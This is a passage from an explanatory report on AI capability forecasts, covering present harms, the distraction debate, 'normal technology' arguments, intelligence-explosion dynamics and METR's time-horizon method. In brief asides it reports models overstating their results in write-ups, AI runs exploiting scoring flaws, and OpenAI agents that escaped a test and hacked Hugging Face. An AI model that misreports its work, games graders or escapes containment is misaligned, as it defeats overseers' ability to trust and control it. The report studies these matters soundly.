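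The last charge is that warnings of doom work as advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that anyone who says a technology could destroy civilisation also vouches for its power, and so for its market value. Houser adds that weapons makers and cult leaders have profited from predictions of apocalypse before. Profit gives AI executives a motive to issue warnings, but it doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic after four months, which he did because he thought the company was gambling with everyone's future. A commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false either, since weapons makers also profit from products that are deadly. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes catastrophic harm seriously and objects to private companies having such power.

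### The harms they want put first

The harms critics cite include pollution, unsafe products, lost and degraded work, discrimination, the use of creative work without payment, surveillance, and decisions nobody takes responsibility for. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

Elon Musk's xAI relied heavily on natural gas turbines to power its data centre Colossus 1. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, residents protested and went to court over the pollution, and several other operators have since copied the method. On-site generators let a company open a data centre without waiting years for a grid connection or new renewable power. This harm is closely tied to the curve because companies are in a hurry to add computing power.

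A growing number of wrongful-death and negligence lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged severe delusions and contributed to suicides and killings. These claims remain unproven. The lawsuits rely on the principles that apply to any dangerous product, as the critics recommend, so their outcomes will show how far existing law can go.

American employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm whose figures Luccioni and LaCroix use. An employer's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause, and the critics suspect that AI is often an excuse. Workers lose their jobs either way, but the distinction matters for policy because the harm comes from AI's capability if it can do the work and from hype if it can't. Other workers keep their occupation on worse terms. Bender describes translators whose work dried up after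 ChatGPT appeared, and who were then offered less money to correct machine translations.

Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of discrimination from publishing. Authors have lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs because someone suspected them of using AI, and this has disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite writers. Early studies also found that AI-text detectors were biased against non-native speakers. The case about creative work ended with Anthropic agreeing in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement.

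As evidence on surveillance, Bender cites a 2025 study of computer-vision papers and the patents that drew on them. In the 1990s, about as many papers were used in surveillance patents as were used only in other patents. By the 2010s, the number used in surveillance patents had grown fivefold, while the number used only in other patents had hardly changed. Her example of lost accountability is Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. The stated aim was to prevent corruption. Bender objects that awarding tenders takes judgment, and that voters elected people to exercise it.

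These cases appeal as a basis for law in large part because none of them depends on a forecast. But some of the harms, including job losses and harm from persuasive chatbots, would probably get worse if AI became more capable. So even someone who cares only about present harms has a reason to want an accurate capability curve.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalize the accusation that public talk of existential risk, by which they mainly mean the risk of human extinction, distracts from the harms AI causes today. Premise 1 is that such talk has four effects. Premise 2 is that if it has those effects, it distracts from today's harms. The table gives their objections to each part of premise 1.

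| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the worry | Not necessarily; money can support work on present and future risks |
| (b) Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics, politicians and civil society groups also speak up | Unlikely; executives have long dominated such debates, usually by playing risks down | It could, but companies lobby this way in many industries |
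| (c) AI companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence; Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" | Companies seem to use other methods, such as the agreements that allegedly stopped OpenAI staff from alerting regulators | Somewhat, if companies play down present harms; but frightening people invites regulation |
| (d) Politicians write laws for future AI | Doubtful; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias and fraud | Doubtful; the same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle, if duties began only when AI reached some future capability |

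Swoboda and colleagues dispute premise 2, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who worries about extinction has to consider many routes to it, and so may come to care about more kinds of harm. They cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. They admit some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

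That verdict is too confident for 2026, since the paper's evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. Its doubts about effect (c) look weaker now. In August 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman declared that "the Singularity" had already begun, and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg also published long posts about "superhuman AI", according to the notes for *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The stalled bipartisan bill also weakens the doubts about (d). Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute therefore has a stake in the answer, though this doesn't refute the objections.

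The formal version is also narrower than the critics' view. It covers only talk of extinction, while AI Now objects at least as much to promises of AGI. Companies do make those promises to investors, so the objection to (a) barely applies to AI Now's version. The critics also don't need all four effects to make their case. If politicians neglected harmful products because they were busy with hypothetical ones, that alone would be a distraction, whatever happened to investment.

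Swoboda and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that concern for the future must displace concern for the present. California's governor dealt with deepfakes and catastrophic risk in the same period, and he acted on the deepfakes. They accept that there could be some distraction, so the remaining dispute is over how much. Argument alone can't settle that, but researchers have run experiments that bear on it.

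### One word for many machines

A chart labelled "AI capability" implies that AI is one thing, and Bender disputes this. The term covers chatbots as well as programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend films and match faces. She argues that grouping them together lets a salesperson attribute a chatbot's apparent intelligence to all the others. This is a fair complaint about a lot of marketing, but it applies less to METR's chart, because each point there represents a named model attempting specified tasks, and a single language model can now write code, translate and prove theorems.

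Luccioni and LaCroix take Bender's point further and criticise the protesters as well as the companies. They compare alarm about AI to the moral panics that the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972, in which the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn those responsible, experts propose remedies, and the new controls outlast the scare. Such panics usually target a marginalised group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI industry's own leaders spread this one, and that its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their product.

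Luccioni and LaCroix think protests against "AI" make the same mistake. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and posters at demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. In their view, people who fight all of this as a single enemy support the companies' picture of AI as an independent force and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a particular decision, such as running gas turbines near people's homes. They want critics to name the tool they mean. They would apply existing law wherever it fits and add narrow laws where it doesn't, such as Colorado's on discrimination by hiring software.

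Naming the tool is good advice and would improve most capability charts. The claim of a moral panic is less convincing, because a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the danger, and Luccioni and LaCroix give no estimate of the catastrophic risk to compare with the alarm. They say that company leaders and investors are the main promoters of the alarm, but they also mention warnings from some of the field's most respected researchers.

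Their own examples also suggest that broad protest and broad laws can work. By their account, San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction amid public opposition and strain on local resources. They claim that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word has no definite meaning. Yet they welcome a rule in the European Union's AI Act that has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and they report that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted watermarks in response.

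## The case that capability is rising but society changes slowly

Someone can accept every data point on METR's chart and still doubt that the world will change at the same pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of and whose effects institutions will shape. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

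Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the pair's essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might not have understood the thesis.

### Where the brakes are

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the products that companies build with them, the decision to use those products, and their spread through the economy. The examples in the table come from slides in *AI as Normal Technology* that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank audience. The brakes are condensed from the essay.

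| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Some knowledge comes only from costly trials in the real world |
| Products | An AI code editor | Models that do well on tests can be unreliable in use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes in some fields are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Firms have to reorganise work, and laws and habits have to change |

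METR's chart describes only the methods stage, and much can go wrong after that. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Adaptation can also be slow. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged whole factories around electric power.

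If the economy takes 20 years to change, a law that starts 18 months late misses less than a tenth of the change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see little need for drastic measures against superintelligence, and they think such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure and reduce uncertainty about AI. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost work and pollution, which come from systems already in use.

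### From delegating a task to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research Claude does. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Many readers took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching, in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon far surpasses people. Narayanan replied on Substack that "task delegation ≠ task automation ≠ process automation ≠ faster progress ≠ recursive self-improvement ≠ intelligence explosion".

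A person who delegates a task may still have to steer it, so delegation is not the same as automation. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index. Claude's share of work at the highest level of autonomy was still zero. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

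Narayanan expects humans to remain a bottleneck in most intellectual jobs even if AI does 100% of the tasks. People can give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but he thinks they will still have to do the work that connects those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because each point where people step in is a chance to keep control.

A more automated process might not bring faster progress either. Narayanan cites software, where many people expected in 2025 that programmers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they still need programmers. They release software somewhat faster, but he sees no clear improvement for its users. Science has a similar problem, which he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual researchers have become more productive, while collective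 progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

Progress can also speed up without recursive self-improvement, as long as people still choose the goals and judge the results. Even if a company built a closed loop, it might not lead to a runaway increase in capability. Narayanan thinks the limits on superintelligence lie outside the laboratory, so faster research would not remove them.

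His argument about progress is the weakest part of his case. He says true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so the software precedent, which is about a year old, is too recent to show that automation doesn't speed up progress. AI research also has a rough measure of output that most sciences lack, which is how well the next model performs. METR's assessment found that Anthropic's pace of progress on that measure has roughly doubled. His point about work that is hard to specify is stronger, and it can be partly tested with the AI companies' own data.

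### What AI does with real research tasks

OpenAI published the most detailed figures of this kind in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. They cover tasks that its researchers handed to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

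| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company whose agents perform this unevenly can give them a lot of work and still have to wait for people to do the difficult parts.

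These figures are weaker evidence of slow capability growth than they first appear. In October, the agents' success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it fell by another 11 points at the next doubling, agents would complete about 24% of tasks lasting eight to 16 hours, roughly their March rate on tasks lasting two to four hours. The task length they could handle at that rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, about as fast as METR's recent trend. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They could have learned to pick more suitable tasks, which would make the agents' progress look greater than it was, or started delegating harder ones, which would make it look smaller.

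The researchers value their agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. Yet The Rundown AI reports that staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. When OpenAI sampled the ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra, staff credited those in the sample to humans, though they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

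*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) directly tested whether models can invent ideas. It asked two models to devise a training method and compared their results with those of a recent human method the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

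In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that other researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the study comes from Narayanan's own team. He puts little weight on it because he thinks developers might soon overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgment.

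Both tests suggest that AI models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing, and METR's evaluators saw the same weakness when they asked models to design new tests. How long this gap will last is uncertain, given how badly forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics.

### Minutes or days

Ramez Naam's comparison of forecasts with company data found the scenario AI 2027 too optimistic by a factor of more than 100. It also covers METR's chart. When METR has not measured a model's time horizon, forecasters estimate it from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Naam made these estimates for the models in use at OpenAI and Google, then compared them with the length of real tasks on which those companies' agents succeeded 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and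 41 times too long for Google.

He also compared the companies' figures with that of the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, ratios that imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer because they compare the same models on both sides.

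Naam blames the selection of test tasks. Benchmarks need answers that a machine can grade, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messier ones of ordinary work. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with the rapid gains at lower success rates if agents' ability to complete longer tasks some of the time is improving faster than their ability to complete short ones reliably. Reliability matters more to an employer who can't check every result.

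In an addendum, he addresses three objections to his post. One is that ECI may be the wrong index. Converting an estimate from one scale to another certainly adds error, but AI 2027 is older than ECI, and its predicted task lengths are off by even more. A poor index therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The missing data could support either side. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic's agents are that far ahead.

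The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that doesn't exist. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% success. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes might then reflect impossible requests as much as the AI's limitations.

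The gap is safer to judge at 50% success, where impossible requests matter less. OpenAI's October figures put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours. METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which would have grown to about 50 hours by mid-October if it doubled every 3.6 months. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, its horizon on the rest would be about four hours, still a twelfth of the projected 50. This check is crude and mixes two companies' models, but it still leaves a large gap.

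Part of that gap may come from how people count human time. Kwa and colleagues, in the paper behind METR's chart, found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours can take an insider one, and OpenAI's researchers are mostly insiders. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's work. That doesn't show that progress is slow, because the chart could overstate task lengths and still get their growth rate roughly right.

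### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The most famous statistic for the slow view comes from METR's own experiments with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

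METR's time horizon for the best models at that point was around 50 minutes, so its chart and its trial seemed to conflict. To find out why, METR gave an AI agent working alone 18 of the tasks, which had taken the developers 1.3 hours on average. *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) compares the results of automatic tests and human review. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that people reviewed was ready to use without changes. It lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was too untidy for the project. Most benchmarks use only automatic tests, so they would have counted the passing code as finished.

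The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect.

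METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so the experiment had started to lose the people and tasks that AI could help most. Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is applying a number from one setting to another, which is the mistake Narayanan's camp sees in the other side.

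Still, the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect on work they had just done. OpenAI's survey relies on the same kind of self-assessment, so a researcher's willingness to trade colleagues for agents is weak evidence of how much faster the research is going.

### Use spreads faster than profit

AI use is common across the economy but still shallow. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

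The profit figure comes from a survey, and companies may find it hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in a year. Still, if laboratory gains passed quickly into business results, one would expect the share to rise. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, asks why people still do so many short tasks themselves. Billions of people still write emails, for example, though most take less than an hour. The essay's main explanation is that METR's horizons come from a narrow range of tasks and may not carry over to others.

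Some kinds of adoption are very fast, however. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling at least every 2.6 months, which is faster than METR's curve. Growth was fastest outside the tool's original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI was studying its own product, and fast growth is easier from a small base, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people will take decades to try AI.

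Electricity's slow spread may be a misleading guide to the early stages of AI's spread, because a factory had to buy motors and wiring, while an office worker can start using an agent in an afternoon. The comparison fits adaptation better, since that worker can't redesign the company, change its contracts or decide who is liable for the agent's mistakes.

### When the laboratory is the first adopter

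People who expect a fast takeoff argue that these adoption figures could miss rapid progress, because AI companies can use their own products without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. If AI takes over AI research, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while adoption statistics barely move, and the products they eventually released would be far more capable than the ones today's estimates are based on.

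FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that automation would expand each leading lab's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By October, agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time has moved in the predicted direction, though it measures activity rather than useful work. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

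In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thus conceded that a discontinuity could undermine the framework, and today's adoption figures can't settle whether one is coming. He did deny that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

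Whether the loop would run away depends on its strength. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain one-fifth as large. The gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the first one, and the process dies away. It keeps going only if each gain produces another at least as large. Naam admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI, and he wrote before METR published its assessment.

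Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, highlights generation time, which is how long one trip around the self-improvement loop takes. If every generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes six months to build, growth is an ordinary exponential. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). Such near-vertical growth requires generation time to shrink rapidly to zero, but training runs and experiments take time. Even with a floor of one month per generation, though, capability could double 12 times a year, a 4,096-fold increase, so ruling out an infinite explosion does not remove the concern about a very large finite one.

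The evidence that the loop has started also has another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic had no speed-up then, but had one of similar size in late 2025. It may have got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, only later. If so, its recent acceleration is weak evidence that AI is improving AI. Seeing whether Anthropic's pace rises again or settles at the new rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

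Introducing Naam's September essay on his blog, the economist Noah Smith predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) argued that whether one happens is probably the wrong debate for AI safety. Some dangers also don't depend on adoption. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, which didn't require any business to reorganise its work. Slow diffusion protects jobs far better than it protects against a laboratory accident or a criminal with a capable model.

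Narayanan wants regulators to focus on the closed loop, which he considers a better target than thresholds for computing power or harm. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely. It also wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress towards it publicly. A regulator could not rely on business surveys for this and would need the kind of internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

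## Whether measured capability grows exponentially

Capability has no natural unit, so any estimate of how fast it grows depends on how it is measured. METR measures it in human working time, and on that measure growth has looked exponential since 2019. Most technical disputes about the chart concern how METR converts a list of passes and failures into a number of minutes.

### From 228 tasks to one point on the chart

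METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions, for example to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, in some cases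 because too few people succeeded, so it used a time supplied by an expert.

Next, each AI attempts every task six times. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the AI passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the score if it did. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

The last step is a curve fit. METR assumes that an AI's chance p of completing a task that takes humans t minutes follows this formula:

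log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects how able the AI is, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR finds the a and b that best match the AI's passes and failures, then solves for the task length at which p is 50%.

For a hypothetical AI with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the odds at 50% are even and their natural logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2/0.6 = 7 and the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes.

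The ratio between those two horizons depends only on b. With b at 0.6, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, however capable the AI is. So when the two lines on METR's chart rise in parallel, the second confirms the first less than it seems to. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, made a similar point in a January 2026 note for METR about the limits of the measure. Because a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks, an AI that gets better at very long tasks can even have a shorter 80% horizon as a result.

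The formula would put the invented AI's 99% horizon at 38 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons for that level. Kwa thinks METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to do so. A few faulty tasks would ruin the result, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 99% at any length.

A 128-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In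 their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has just failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on a second run than a 50% success rate suggests.

### Outgrowing the ruler

The first version of the chart, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and gave the seven-month doubling time. Only 14 of those tasks took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, which raised the number of such tasks to 31 and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024. The change also narrowed the confidence intervals. On the old set, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, with the upper bound 11 times the lower. On the enlarged set, the upper bound was about four times the lower.

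Those tasks soon became too easy for the models as well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra had explained in March that there were few very long tasks, that the human completion times for them were more often guesses, and that the best models were close to passing every task.

Little information remains at that point. With the invented AI's slope of 0.6, an AI with a 32-hour horizon should pass about 77% of eight-hour tasks and 51% of 30-hour tasks, while one with a 64-hour horizon should pass about 86% and 66%. On 31 tasks between eight and 30 hours long, the difference is three to five passes, so that many lucky runs could double the estimated horizon.

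METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its title says that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues had a practical problem as well as a statistical one, because having four people each do 50 tasks of 40 hours would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the added tasks are estimates.

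For the update, METR also tested judgment, with weaker results. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At designing evaluations, METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is progress, though METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. But two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

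The update left the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months. An estimate like that needs many models because a comparison of only two is imprecise. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 137 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed six months later with about 12 hours. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every two and a half months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time based on those two models could be anywhere from just over five weeks to five months.

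### Odd tasks and few testers

In *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), the critic Nathan Witkin objected that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed too few people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, while most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and goals that no program can score. In his note for METR, Kwa added that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Developers can also train models on anything a program can grade, so tests graded this way will tend to overstate the models' abilities.

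In some kinds of work, the time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that it predicted AI success badly on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found something similar for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price was unrelated to whether AI could do it, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

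METR replies that when it applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A constant gap delays the trend without changing its slope. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which is a delay of about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four years if they double every seven months.

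A growing gap would be more serious, because the chart's slope would then overstate progress on ordinary work. The gap could grow if developers train models mainly on tasks a computer can check, and Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research tasks is widening. The fields METR examined also mostly had gradable answers, so its reply doesn't settle this part of Witkin's objection.

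The complaint about human testers is easier to check, because METR publishes its data. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. He let them vary to reflect how few people had attempted each task, and he counted failed attempts as evidence that a task is long. The results for the level and the slope were very different:

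| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because if METR's human times were all double the true values, correcting them would halve every horizon, which would move the line down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

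An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose an AI's measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 14.4 months, which is four doublings at 3.6 months each. If the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours and the one-hour tasks are timed correctly, there were only three doublings, at 4.8 months each. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. Witkin's objection therefore casts more doubt on any single horizon than on the long-run trend, but the evidence for the recent acceleration depends on the long tasks, which have the least human data.

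### The S-curve that arrived too early

Ge and colleagues accepted METR's time horizons but disputed the exponential trend fitted to them. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and estimated its inflection point at 6 June 2025.

They also proposed an explanation in which an AI's horizon is roughly the product of its base ability and its ability to reason in steps. Base ability grew as developers trained larger models on more data. Developers began to train seriously for reasoning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. When one factor levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep the product rising. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, only another breakthrough would keep growth exponential.

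METR defends its exponential by saying that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also argues that early data can't show where a ceiling is, but this weakens its own case too, because such data can't rule out a ceiling either. Ge and colleagues claim little more than that. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are.

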